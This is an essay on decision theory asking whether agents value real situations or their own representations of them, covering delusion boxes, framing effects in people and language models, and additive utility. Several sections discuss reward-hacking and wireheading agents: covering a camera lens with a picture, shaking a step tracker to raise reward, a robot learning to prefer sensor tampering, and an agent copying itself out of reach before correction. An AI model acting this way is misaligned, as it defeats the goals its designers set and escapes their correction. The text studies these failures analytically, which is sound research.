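One of his two worked examples has a variable that works like a switch. Every fourth step, it is set to on or off at random, and it stays there until the next random setting. The agent can see the switch unless it turns on a delusion box, in which case it sees whatever it likes. It gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts the switch's position one step ahead. If it keeps watching, it is always right about three steps out of four and right half the time about the other, so its average utility is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it leaves the box on permanently, it can only guess, and its average is 0.5, so it doesn't leave the box on. In his other example, the agent has to match a variable that it never sees and must infer from two that it does see. It leaves the box off here too, because there is a 1 per cent chance at each step that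 something will disrupt the pattern, so its inferences would get worse the longer it went without watching.

Both agents refuse the box because they need information. Hibbard acknowledges that this reason disappears in an environment without chance events, where an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without looking. Even in the switch example, the agent could use the box for the three predictable steps and turn it off in time for the next random one, with no loss of utility. There is nothing wrong with that, but in both examples the agent has no influence on the variable it is trying to match. The examples therefore don't cover an agent that could make the world worse by choosing a pleasant delusion, which is the choice in the experience machine and pond cases.

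### Three ways to score a covered lens

Suppose the keeper has time for only one job. Stocking the pond puts fish in it with probability 0.8, and the screen then shows whether the pond has fish. Taping a picture of carp over the camera lens makes the screen always show fish, but the pond has fish with probability 0.1. A pond with fish is worth 1, and a pond without fish is worth 0. Three keepers agree on these probabilities but score the options differently.

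| What the keeper scores | Stock the pond | Cover the lens |
|---|---|---|
| What the screen will show | 0.8 | 1 |
| What the keeper will believe later, if fooled | 0.8 | 1 |
| What the keeper's present model predicts for the pond | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The pond-scorer stocks the pond. The screen-scorer covers the lens, much as Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent uses the delusion box. The belief-scorer also covers the lens, provided it expects to forget doing so, because it will then be certain there are fish.

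JGWeissman (2010), in *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility*, explains the difference between the last two. Suppose an agent has a function, CalculateUtility, that works out the utility of the world from what the agent knows at the time. A programmer could tell the agent to choose the action after which it expects CalculateUtility to return the highest number. Such an agent would rather believe falsely that it has achieved its goals than achieve them. Or the programmer could tell the agent to run CalculateUtility now on the results it expects from each action. This agent gives the covered lens 0.1, because it knows when it chooses that the picture is a picture.

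In the notation used so far, if a is the action and r′ is the representation that the keeper will have afterwards, the belief-scorer maximises

E[v(r′) | a],

and the pond-scorer maximises

Σ P(w | a) U(w).

For a keeper who remembers everything and draws the right conclusions from it, the two formulas always give the same number. What such a keeper will believe, averaged over everything it might see, equals what it believes now. The belief-scorer would know about the picture and give the covered lens 0.1, like the pond-scorer. The formulas come apart only if the keeper expects to forget or to reason badly. If it will forget with probability f, the belief-scorer values the covered lens at

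f × 1 + (1 − f) × 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.9f,

which is more than 0.8 once f is above 7/9, or about 0.78. The belief-scorer would therefore be glad of a drug that erased its memory of the tape, whereas for the pond-scorer such a drug would add nothing.

The pond-scorer has no more access to the pond than the others do. Its probabilities come from its model, and it scores the pond that the model describes. But the future the model predicts if the lens is covered contains both an almost certainly empty pond and a contented keeper in front of a screen. The pond-scorer scores that future by the imagined pond, while the belief-scorer uses the imagined keeper. De Blanc (2009), in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, makes this point against the argument that because only the state of your mind affects your decisions, you can only choose between experiences you anticipate. He thinks the argument confuses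 the mind making the calculation with the future minds it imagines. The inputs to the calculation have to be in your mind now, but they can describe anything you can imagine about the future, such as how many people are alive or how many of them have ice cream.

A commenter on de Blanc's post correctly points out that an agent has only its sense data, including data about its own internal state, and must reconstruct the world from them before scoring it. Any utility function on the world that the agent can compute is therefore a function of its data. But two functions of the same data can still differ in whether they score the data themselves or the world inferred from them. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) shows how to convert a utility function on states of the world into one on histories of actions and observations, by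 averaging over the states that are probable given the history. If the keeper tapes a picture over the lens and then sees carp, the converted function gives that history a low value because there are probably no fish, while the screen-scorer's function gives it a high one.

The pond-scorer acts for the sake of the situation in the sense that its choice depends on what it learns about the pond. If a biologist persuaded it that carp breed well near a darkened camera, so that covering the lens would give a 0.9 chance of fish, it would cover the lens. If the biologist later admitted to an error, it would go back to stocking the pond. Neither statement from the biologist would affect the screen-scorer's choice, because it gets carp on the screen either way.

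None of this rules out the representation view, because the numbers in the table can't show whether the pond-scorer would give the same future the same value if it were described in a different but equally accurate way.

### Changing what one will want

Covering a lens changes what the keeper will see, taking a memory drug changes what it will believe, and other changes would affect what it wants. Hibbard uses this last kind of change to explain why he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict. He predicts from his model that if he did, he would stop valuing his health and his relationships with his wife and others close to him. As an addict he might be satisfied, but he judges that future by what he cares about now.

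*Model-based Utility Functions* contains a proof that an ideal agent would behave similarly. The agent can replace its own program, including its utility function, but it judges the results by its present utility function. For a switch to increase utility, the new program would have to do better than the old one at some later point, as judged by the present utility function. But the old program by definition always picks whatever does best by that function, so there can be no such point. The proof assumes that the agent switches only for a definite gain and discounts the future at a constant rate, and that nothing in the environment can read or alter its program.

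As Hibbard notes, the proof does not depend on the utility function being model-based. An agent that judges futures by its present values will keep those values, whether they concern the environment or its own observations. An agent that scores its observations would therefore protect its preference for the delusion box as firmly as a model-based agent would protect its own values.

The same principle matters for an agent that acts for somebody else. A helper that aims to satisfy the keeper might find it easier to persuade the keeper to enjoy an empty pond than to stock it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes a utility function that scores outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another. With such a function, the helper could score next year's pond by what the keeper wants today, and would gain nothing by persuasion. But it would also ignore any good reasons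 the keeper found for changing their mind. The book does discuss how AI systems could adapt to the values of an evolving humanity.

### When the model is at fault

The pond-scorer relies on the accuracy of its model, so a prankster with a photograph can still fool it into leaving an empty pond unstocked. Hibbard replies to this kind of objection that agents with bad models have more basic problems than wireheading. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

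This is reasonable, because a false belief about a pistol is not a preference for false beliefs. The pond-scorer deceived by someone else would want to know about the picture and would change its behaviour if it found out. But in the pistol example, the error comes from outside the agent. An agent that could choose its own model might choose one in which the pond is always full. Hibbard's definition prevents this by having the agent choose the model that best explains the past, regardless of how much utility that model predicts. People sometimes let what they want affect what they believe. For example, a keeper who spent a lot of money on carp may find it hard to believe that they are dead.

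The model also has to include the agent itself. Everitt and Hutter point out that standard theories treat agents as separate from their environments, although in reality an environment can damage or alter an agent directly. They distinguish agents that take such changes to themselves into account from agents that don't. Suppose a keeper plans to take an addictive drug tonight and feed the fish every morning from then on. If it assumes it will stick to the plan whatever happens, it will expect healthy fish. If it accounts for the drug's effect on it, it will expect to stop feeding them. In both cases the keeper cares about the pond and not the screen, but this stops it from taking the drug only if it predicts how the drug will change it.

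Even an undamaged model leaves things out, so very different situations can correspond to the same state of the model. If the keeper's model contains only the variable "fish present", it represents a pond of healthy carp and a pond of dying carp identically. Let f(w) be the state of the model that corresponds to situation w. If f(w) = f(w′), the agent cannot prefer w to w′, even if the difference might matter greatly to someone with a better model. A supporter of the representation view could conclude from this that the agent values states of its model after all.

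The natural reply is that the agent values a partial situation, there being fish in the pond, just as people do with most of their goals. This reply works as long as the model's state picks out the right set of worlds. It is harder to defend if the agent would regret the dying carp once it learned to tell them from healthy ones, because the old state then seems to have stood for something the agent never quite wanted. What an agent should do with its values when its model changes is a separate problem.

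A model's most dangerous omission is the difference between the pond and the screen. If the camera has always been accurate, "fish in the pond" and "fish on the screen" have always occurred together, and the simplest model might use one variable for both. An agent that scored this variable could end up covering the lens without realising that it had lost anything. Hibbard's agent avoids this by experimenting. In the switch example, it turns on the delusion box for a step or two, turns it off again, and finds the switch where it would have been anyway. To explain this, it needs a separate variable for the switch, so it has to try the delusion box to learn what it would lose by using it.

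### Agents that learn what to value

Hibbard's designer writes down what the agent should value. Many actual agents instead learn it from rewards, and they may come to value the reward itself or the sensor that produces it. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, discusses a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton for agents that learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurements such as a user's heart rate, sleep and steps. Byrnes points out that if the reward depends on the steps a wearable tracker records, the agent could increase its reward by taking the tracker from the user and attaching it to a paint shaker. This would give the tracker false input, as the picture of carp does to the camera.

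But Byrnes doesn't think that such an agent would necessarily try to maximise its reward. The agents he discusses have both a reward function and a value function. The reward function scores what has already happened. The agent learns the value function from those scores and uses it to judge plans before carrying them out. Training brings the value function closer to the reward function, but the two can still give different scores to situations that the agent has never been in, and the agent uses the value function to decide whether to enter those situations.

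His clearest example is a person who refuses a highly addictive drug. The brain's reward function would score taking the drug as good, but the person's learned values score the plan as bad, so the person rejects it. Some people change their own reward function to fit their values, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram or an opioid addict takes naltrexone. These examples are a reply to anyone who infers from Ring and Orseau that all agents trained by reward must end up wireheading. Ring and Orseau's agent directly calculates how much reward each plan will bring, while the agents Byrnes describes judge a plan by what they have learned to value so far.

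An agent can lose this protection through experience. Suppose a robot keeper gets a reward of 1 whenever its camera shows fish, and has learned to value stocking the pond at 0.8. It has never covered the lens, and it values doing so at only 0.1, because it associates rewards with ponds that have fish. Then a prankster tapes a picture of carp over the lens. The robot gets its reward, and a typical learning rule moves the value of a covered lens part of the way towards 1. If it moves halfway each time, the value rises from 0.1 to 0.55, then to 0.775 and then to about 0.89, so after three such pranks the robot prefers covering the lens to stocking the pond.

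Byrnes sees the gap between reward and value as a problem for designers because it makes what an agent will try to do hard to predict, especially if the agent can edit its own reward function. Correcting the value function afterwards may be too late if the agent's plan was to copy itself somewhere out of reach. He says that neither he nor anyone else yet has a good plan for making such agents care about what their designers intend.

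The robot also shows a problem with the experiments that Hibbard's agent relies on. That agent can safely try the delusion box because a fixed specification determines its values and the experiment only improves its model. If an agent learns its values from rewards, it learns the difference between the pond and the screen from the same experiment, but it also gains a reason to prefer the screen.

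## One outcome under two descriptions: should value be independent of representation?

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) changed the wording of a choice about an epidemic but kept the facts the same.

### Six hundred lives

Students imagined that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group read that 400 people would die under programme C, while under programme D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

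| Wording | People asked | Chose the certain programme | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (A or B) | 152 | 72% | 28% |
| Lives lost (C or D) | 155 | 22% | 78% |

Saving 200 of the 600 means that 400 die, so A and C are the same programme, and B and D are the same gamble. Each student saw only one wording, so none gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently under the other wording, because the share choosing the certain programme was 50 points lower in the second group. Tversky and Kahneman observed the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

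They explain it with prospect theory, their account of how people judge risky options. People pick a reference point and value each result as a gain or a loss from it, and each additional life saved or lost matters less than the one before. As a rough illustration, suppose saving x lives is worth √x and losing x lives is worth −√x. As gains, the certain programme is worth √200, or about 14.1, and the gamble is worth a third of √600, or about 8.2. As losses, the certain programme is worth −√400, or −20, and the gamble is worth two-thirds of −√600, or about −16.3. People would therefore prefer the certain programme when they count from 600 deaths, but the gamble when they count from none. The full theory also has people underweight moderate and high probabilities, which makes a certain gain more attractive and a certain loss more unpleasant.

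Preferences can also reverse without words like "saved" and "die". In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, where one participant in ten actually played, one group considered a two-stage game. The first stage had a 75 per cent chance of ending the game with no prize. Anyone who got past it would receive either a sure $30 or an 80 per cent chance of $45, but had to choose between them before the game began. Here 74 per cent chose the $30. A different group chose between a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $45, and only 42 per cent chose the $30. The two problems offer the same chances of the same prizes, because 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Tversky and Kahneman think that people ignored the first stage because their choice could not affect it, and so treated the $30 as certain.

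The epidemic result has held up well. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) tested it and 12 other psychological findings in 36 samples totalling 6,344 people, and framing was among the ten that replicated consistently. Gaines, a political scientist, failed to reproduce the result during the Covid pandemic, when an epidemic was no longer hypothetical, but other researchers succeeded at the time. Otterbring and colleagues (2021), whose study is listed in FORRT's catalogue of replications, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, found the effect for both real and hypothetical diseases.

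A more basic doubt is whether the two wordings mean the same thing. David Mandel suggested that the effect comes from how people interpret the wording. If they take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", for example, fewer than 400 might die, so they can reasonably prefer that description. Joe and Leif (2013) tested this in *Exactly*, on the blog Data Colada, and found that the effect survived more precise wording.

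### Language models

An experimenter can put both wordings to the same language model without the model remembering its other answer. But the model has probably read about the original experiment, and this can distort the results. In tests of gpt-oss-120B, *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found almost no framing effect when the prompt did not name the experiment, because the model nearly always chose the certain option. When the prompt named it, the model chose the certain option 99.4 per cent of the time when outcomes were described as gains and 37.5 per cent when they were described as losses. The gap was even larger in an invented story that wasn't about medicine, so the model wasn't just repeating the textbook figures. It may have learned how people are supposed to behave in framing experiments and answered that way.

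In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice on high-stakes decisions, stating the same odds either as the chance of a good result or as the chance of a bad one. The type of recommendation changed in 32.4 per cent of the matched sets of questions. In most of these cases, the model became more or less uncertain rather than reversing its advice. The differences were larger than those from repeating the same question, so they weren't just noise. Putting the probabilities into a standard form reduced them substantially.

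### Selling the same pond twice

These results show that evaluations often depend on wording, but not that they shouldn't. Tversky and Kahneman compare a change of wording to a change of viewpoint. Where you stand may affect which of two neighbouring mountains looks taller, but not which one is taller, and they argue that rational preferences should likewise stay the same when the wording changes. The comparison is convincing if options have values that stay the same under every description, as a mountain's height stays the same from every viewpoint. Someone who holds the representation view would deny that options have such values, so a better argument would not assume it.

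The usual argument of this kind involves a series of trades that decision theorists call a money pump. Suppose a keeper values a pond at 10 when thinking of it as two-thirds stocked, and at 7 when thinking of it as a third short. A trader describes the pond as two-thirds stocked and sells it to the keeper for 10, then points out that it is a third short and buys it back for 7. The trader now has the pond and 3 of the keeper's money, and can repeat the trades. After ten rounds, the keeper has lost 30 and gained nothing.

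Even a supporter of the representation view should find this worrying. Each trade looks fine to the keeper under the description used at the time, but together the trades leave the keeper with less money and no pond, which is not a good result under any description of the pond.

The argument assumes that the keeper doesn't notice it is always the same pond. A keeper who noticed could refuse to sell for less than the purchase price. This would stop the losses without changing how much the keeper values the pond under either description, so the argument supports keeping track of one's trades as much as it supports representation-invariance.

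It also assumes that the trader controls the wording. Suppose instead that the pond always costs 8.5 and its description varies by chance. The keeper will buy when the pond sounds well stocked and sell when it sounds understocked, but will lose nothing except any fees because the price never changes. To profit from the keeper, a trader has to choose the description and the price together.

People can nevertheless lose money without going round in circles. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions to make at the same time. They could have a sure gain of $240 or a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000, and they could have a sure loss of $750 or a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. The most common combination, which 73 per cent chose, was the sure gain with the risky loss. Only 3 per cent chose the risky gain with the sure loss. Adding up each pair gives:

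| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain, risky loss | win $240 | lose $760 |
| Risky gain, sure loss | win $250 | lose $750 |

The popular combination is $10 worse whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman offered the combined options to 86 other people, everyone chose the better one. A modified version with real payoffs produced a similar pattern. Both assumptions of the trading argument hold here, because the experimenters decided how to present the options and most people did not notice the combined effect of their choices.

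### When the words carry information

The encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* gives the usual definition of a framing effect as a systematic difference between decisions based on equivalent descriptions. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue that researchers have not fully specified what "equivalent" should mean. Even when two descriptions are true in exactly the same worlds, a speaker's choice between them can be informative. In an earlier experiment by McKenzie and Nelson, people were more likely to call a cup "half empty" rather than "half full" if it had started out full. A listener who hears "half empty" can therefore reasonably guess that someone has been drinking from the cup.

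Sher and McKenzie call two descriptions information-equivalent if a listener can't infer anything relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. They argue that a framing effect is evidence of irrationality only if the descriptions are information-equivalent. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to minced beef, which people rate more highly when its label says "75% lean" than when it says "25% fat". The traditional explanation is that "lean" has nicer associations, but shoppers may instead infer from "75% lean" that the beef is leaner than most.

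The keeper's values of 10 and 7 could come about in the same way. Suppose that half of all ponds at this level are filling up and half are emptying, and that the keeper values a filling pond at 11 and an emptying one at 6. Honest sellers call a filling pond "two-thirds stocked" 80 per cent of the time and "a third short" the rest of the time, and do the reverse for an emptying pond. The keeper's expected utilities are then

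v("two-thirds stocked") = 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 6 = 10  
v("a third short") = 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 6 = 7

This keeper has fixed values for ponds and draws the right conclusions from what sellers say. The keeper values the pond differently under the two descriptions only because they are evidence for different situations. Once the keeper realises that the trader picks the words to suit each sale, the words stop being evidence. The keeper then values the pond at 8.5 under both descriptions, and the money pump stops working.

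This explanation is convincing for the cup and beef examples. It may also account for part of the epidemic result, since people could infer that an official who talks about saving 200 people is recommending the programme. It is harder to apply to the two-stage game, where both versions describe winning the same sums and it isn't clear what anyone could learn from the speaker's mention of a first stage.

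### When sameness is hard to see

Someone who wants to give equivalent descriptions the same value must first recognise that they are equivalent. For example, two tickets might offer the same prize. One pays if the pump and the filter both work, or if the neighbour helps. The other pays unless either the pump fails and the neighbour doesn't help, or the filter fails and the neighbour doesn't help. The tickets pay in the same circumstances, but few people would see this at a glance. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, use an example with this logical structure to show that standard theories require agents to recognise every logical equivalence.

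An agent can compare the tickets by checking all eight combinations of three yes-or-no facts, but the 300 variables that Pollock considered would have about 10^90 combinations. Cleverer methods exist, but nobody knows one that is fast in every case. Recognizing other equivalences requires knowledge of the subject. Blume and colleagues point out that you have to know something about baseball to see that a team with "a weak defense" is a team with bad pitching or poor fielding.

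Therefore, no real agent could be representation-invariant for every pair of descriptions. This limit hardly excuses the students, who only had to subtract 200 from 600, but they had no particular reason to do so because they saw only one description and had nothing to compare it with. To avoid the effect, they would have needed a habit of restating every problem in a standard form, as Zhang and colleagues did with their probabilities.

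More information does not seem to replace this kind of work. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that answer directly, without reasoning first, and let them open cards with further details about the options. The gap between gain and loss wordings became negligible (within 10 points) in only two of the 18 combinations of model and card limit. The wording still swayed the model in ten, and six were inconclusive. By contrast, models that reason before answering are largely insensitive to the wording, according to a finding by Ge and colleagues that the paper cites. Perhaps reasoning helps them detect that the descriptions match, though they may also recognise a famous experiment and give the answer expected of a rational person.

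### Theories that start from descriptions

In the standard theory of decisions, which Leonard Savage set out in 1954, an action is a function that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. Two descriptions of the same function describe the same action, so the theory cannot represent a preference between them.

Blume and colleagues start from descriptions instead, without assuming any states or outcomes. Their agent chooses among simple programs of the form "if t then a else b", where t is a test (a yes-or-no statement about the world) and a and b are actions or further programs. They prove that if the agent's preferences satisfy a condition called cancellation, one can construct states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities such that the agent maximises expected utility. Roughly, cancellation means that if two lists of programs produce the same actions overall whatever the tests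 show, the agent can't prefer every program in one list to its counterpart in the other. Among other things, this rules out preferences that go in circles.

Their main example is an experiment by McNeil and colleagues (1982) on treatments for lung cancer. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the period after the operation, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. For radiation the figures are 100, 77 and 22. When people saw these numbers of survivors, 18 per cent preferred radiation, compared with 44 per cent when they saw the corresponding numbers of deaths.

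Let L be "90 of 100 surgery patients survive the operation" and D be "10 of 100 surgery patients die from the operation". Suppose an agent prefers "if L then operate, else do nothing" to "if D then operate, else do nothing". No utility function on outcomes can express this preference, because L and D are true in the same worlds, so the two programs always have the same outcome.

Blume and colleagues can express it, because their agent need not realise that L and D always go together. It may act as if there were four possibilities:

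| Possibility | Probability | "If L then operate" | "If D then operate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| L and D | 0.5 | operate | operate |
| L but not D | 0.3 | operate | do nothing |
| D but not L | 0.1 | do nothing | operate |
| Neither | 0.1 | do nothing | do nothing |

If operating is worth 1 and doing nothing is worth 0, the program that uses L has an expected utility of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the one that uses D has 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The middle two rows are not real possibilities. Blume and colleagues propose their combined probability, here 0.4, as a measure of how strongly framing affects the agent.

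Although the theory starts from descriptions, it fits the situation view quite well. Operating is worth 1 to the agent in every row of the table, so the agent doesn't care about words for their own sake. Its only mistake is to treat impossible situations as possible. If it accepts that L is true exactly when D is, cancellation requires it to be indifferent between the programs. Blume and colleagues take no position on whether failing to see such equivalences is irrational. They also don't claim that the table describes what goes on in anyone's head, and different probabilities and utilities can often fit the same preferences.

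Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021), in *Language-based Decisions*, use descriptions for the results of actions as well. They write do(φ) for the action of making a statement φ true. Such an action is usually vague. For example, do("the pond has fish") doesn't specify which fish. Bjorndahl and Halpern show that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if it fills in the missing details with the "closest" situation in which φ is true, and then maximises expected utility. Which situation counts as closest depends on the agent and can be worked out from its preferences. Two keepers could therefore have the same beliefs and utilities and still disagree about do("the pond has fish"), because one thinks of carp and the other of pike.

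People might also react differently to a law requiring that every citizen receive at least $15 per hour of work and a law requiring that every business owner pay at least that much. Bjorndahl and Halpern say that their framework allows for this even if the two laws are equivalent. But one of their conditions makes the agent indifferent between do(φ) and do(ψ) whenever φ and ψ are logically equivalent in its own language. To react differently to the two laws, the agent must therefore treat them as separate statements with no logical connection. *Sequential Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2023) extends the framework from single actions to sequences of actions.

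### Preferences that survive noticing

In these theories, an agent stops preferring one description to the other once it accepts that they are equivalent. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that some such preferences can reasonably persist. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek king whose fleet can't sail to Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, and he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter would be the same act.

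Agamemnon knows everything relevant, so a trader would have no ignorance to exploit, and he doesn't seem confused either. Each description of the sacrifice draws attention to a reason that the other leaves out, and a person who considered only one would understand the sacrifice less well.

A supporter of the situation view could reply that Agamemnon values two features of a single situation. Obeying the goddess counts in favour of the sacrifice, killing his daughter counts against it, and he hasn't yet decided how much weight to give each reason. This seems a fair account of most such dilemmas, and it allows him to go on feeling torn after he has decided. But he does have to decide, and he can't kill Iphigenia under one description and spare her under the other.

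### Values attached to thoughts

Byrnes's theory of how the brain evaluates things resembles the representation view. He uses "valence" for a brain signal that measures how appealing a thought is. A thought with positive valence stays in mind and may lead to action, while the brain drops a thought with negative valence and looks for another. For example, someone who thinks "I could open the window" might get up to do it if the thought appeals to them, or let the thought pass if it doesn't.

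On this account, valence belongs to thoughts, not to activities or situations. A person may find the thought "I will go to the gym and keep my New Year's resolution" appealing and "I will go to the loud, cold, smelly gym" unappealing. Which thought comes to mind may therefore determine whether the person goes, and someone who knows this can try to keep the resolution in mind.

Byrnes presents this as a simplified hypothesis about the brain, and it is hard to test by watching what people do. He says it should seem almost tautological that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. If someone does something they claim to dread, he therefore infers that some part of the thought appealed to them. A proper test would require measuring the valence signal in the brain independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain.

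Even if Byrnes is right, thoughts could be the input the brain uses to evaluate a situation. His example of someone who gets up to fetch a sweater suggests this. Walking upstairs isn't pleasant, but the thought is appealing because it includes being warm afterwards, and someone who has that thought wants to be warm, not to have had a thought about warmth. The two thoughts in the gym example mention different facts, since a gym could be quiet and clean while the resolution stayed the same, so that example isn't a strict failure of invariance either. But Byrnes's account doesn't guarantee that two thoughts about the same facts will have the same valence, so it leaves room for framing effects.

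None of this settles how people should evaluate things. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, explain that the modern theory of risky choice was meant to model an ideal decision maker, not to describe real people. If the brain does evaluate thoughts, this would help explain why people fall short of that ideal, but it would not justify a keeper in repeatedly buying back the same pond. The keeper's losses are also no evidence that brains work in some other way.

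Noticing that two descriptions match also doesn't always tell people what to choose. All 86 people who saw the combined gambles chose the better one, because it was better whatever happened. But a student who realises that programmes A and C are the same knows that they should have the same value, not whether to choose them over the gamble. The keeper could stop the money pump by valuing the pond at any number from 7 to 10, as long as it is the same under both descriptions. On the situation view, some of these numbers may be closer than others to what the pond is really worth to the keeper, who could try to find out by thinking more about the pond. On the representation view, the keeper has to settle on a way of thinking about the pond, and there is no further fact about its value that could make that choice wrong.

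## Judging a flat by its features: evaluation part by part

A common way to evaluate something is to score its features and add up the scores. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, a tenant is choosing between two flats. Flat A is small and central and costs £800 a month. Flat B is larger, is in the suburbs and costs £600.

| Feature | Flat A | Flat B |
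|---|---|---|
| Location | +2 | −2 |
| Size | −1 | +3 |
| Cost | −3 | −1 |
| Total | −2 | 0 |

Flat B has the higher total. But suppose the tenant also lists the commute and how late they can get up, and scores each +1 for A and −1 for B. A's total rises to 0 and B's falls to −2, so A is now ahead, although neither flat has changed. The tenant has counted the advantage of a central location three times.

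Partwise evaluation means judging a whole by judging its parts or features and combining the results. Supporters of both views can appeal to it. On the representation view, we should expect agents to evaluate this way because no agent takes in a whole situation. In Pollock's example, people evaluating a plan to make a sandwich think of the effort of going to the kitchen and the pleasure of eating, and ignore the infinitely many other things happening at the same time. They evaluate the parts into which their own representation divides the situation.

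A supporter of the situation view can reply that a commute is part of the world, not just an item on a list. The tenant can value a short commute without picturing the rest of the city, and that value need not depend on how the tenant divides up everything else. We can test these claims by dividing the same thing in different ways and seeing whether its total value changes.

### When scores can be added

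If a flat x has the features x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, the additive form of its utility is

U(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

Each uᵢ is a subvalue function, which scores one feature, taking into account its importance relative to the others. A subvalue differs from the value of learning that a flat has the feature, because the value of learning this also depends on what you believe about the flat's other features. Suppose a size of 200 square metres contributes 6, but flats that large nearly always have rents that contribute −9. Learning that you are going to live in one would then be bad news, worth about −3, even though the size still contributes 6.

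Adding subvalues makes sense only if the tenant's preferences about some features don't depend on the others. The features themselves can still be correlated, as when central flats are usually expensive. Preferences are weakly separable if, whenever two flats differ in just one feature, the tenant's preference between them doesn't depend on the features they share. For example, a tenant might prefer a rent of £400 to one of £500 whatever size and location the two flats share.

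Strong separability extends this to flats that differ in several features. Schwarz describes a tenant who prefers 50 square metres in the centre to 40 square metres at the beach if both cost £500, but prefers the beach flat if both cost £400. The flats in each pair differ in two features, so this reversal doesn't violate weak separability, but it does violate strong separability.

Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that strong separability is what the additive form requires. If at least three features matter to the tenant, and the tenant can rank every combination of them without going round in circles, then an additive utility function fits the ranking exactly when the preferences are strongly separable. (Two features need a stronger condition, and an uncountably infinite number of combinations needs a further technical one.)

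Additive values also take up far less memory. Someone who cares about ten yes-or-no questions may need 1,024 numbers to store a value for every combination of answers, but only 20 to store a score for each answer. For 150 such features, Pollock estimates that an agent would need about 300 numbers, compared with 2^300 entries in a ranking of the combinations. A real agent therefore has a strong reason to evaluate things part by part, whatever it ultimately values.

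### Dividing the same pond

Suppose a keeper scores each part of a pond by the square root of the number of carp in it, then adds the scores. A pond of 100 carp scores √100 = 10 if the keeper treats it as one part, but √50 + √50, or about 14.1, if the keeper treats it as two halves with 50 carp each. If each part gets one point per carp instead, the pond scores 100 however the keeper divides it.

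Let u(s) be the score of a part of size s. Dividing a part into pieces of sizes a and b makes no difference to the total if

u(a + b) = u(a) + u(b).

If this holds for all sizes, each half of a part must score half as much as the whole, each tenth a tenth as much, and so on. As long as larger parts never score less than smaller ones, only rules of the form u(s) = cs, where c is a constant, satisfy the condition. The square root rule gives higher totals to finer divisions because each additional carp in a part adds less than the one before. A rule that squares the size gives lower totals to finer divisions, with 10,000 for the undivided pond and 5,000 in total for the two halves.

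For features that don't have sizes, the corresponding condition is that a feature's score must equal the total score of the smaller features that make it up, provided they don't overlap. If they do overlap, Pollock subtracts the value of the overlap, as one would to find the area covered by two overlapping rugs. Suppose a good location is worth 2 to the tenant, including 1 for the short commute. Together they are worth 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so listing the commute separately no longer gives the central flat an advantage.

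Even when an evaluation is separable, its result can depend on how the situation is divided. Suppose two keepers both use the square root rule, one on the halves of a pond and the other on its quarters. Pond X has 50 carp in one quarter of each half and none in the other two quarters. Pond Y has 16 carp in every quarter. The keeper who uses halves scores X at about 14.1 and Y at about 11.3, so she rates X higher. The keeper who uses quarters scores X at about 14.1 and Y at 16, so he rates Y higher.

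| | Pond X (100 carp) | Pond Y (64 carp) |
|---|---|---|
| Score by halves | √50 + √50 = 14.1 | √32 + √32 = 11.3 |
| Score by quarters | √50 + √50 = 14.1 | 4 × √16 = 16 |

Each keeper has an additive utility function, but the one who scores halves prefers X and the one who scores quarters prefers Y. Debreu's theorem gives conditions under which a set of features allows an additive utility function, but it doesn't determine which set to use.

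This doesn't yet show that the keepers value representations. If fences really divided the ponds, or if different families fished each part and needed each additional carp a little less, one pond of 100 carp and two ponds of 50 would be different situations, and it would be reasonable to care how the carp were spread out. The result is a problem for the situation view only if the lines exist solely on the keeper's map. In that case, a keeper who thinks each additional carp matters less can add up the carp before taking the square root, which gives √(50 + 50) = 10 for the two halves, the same as for the undivided pond.

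### Splitting features and events in experiments

In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) tested whether the weights people give to features depend on how an experimenter divides those features up. They used value trees, diagrams in which broad objectives branch into more specific attributes. Their trees had three objectives, spelled out with three to six attributes, and people assigned a weight to each attribute. If someone gives location a weight of 0.4, the weights they give its parts, such as the commute and the neighbourhood, should add up to 0.4.

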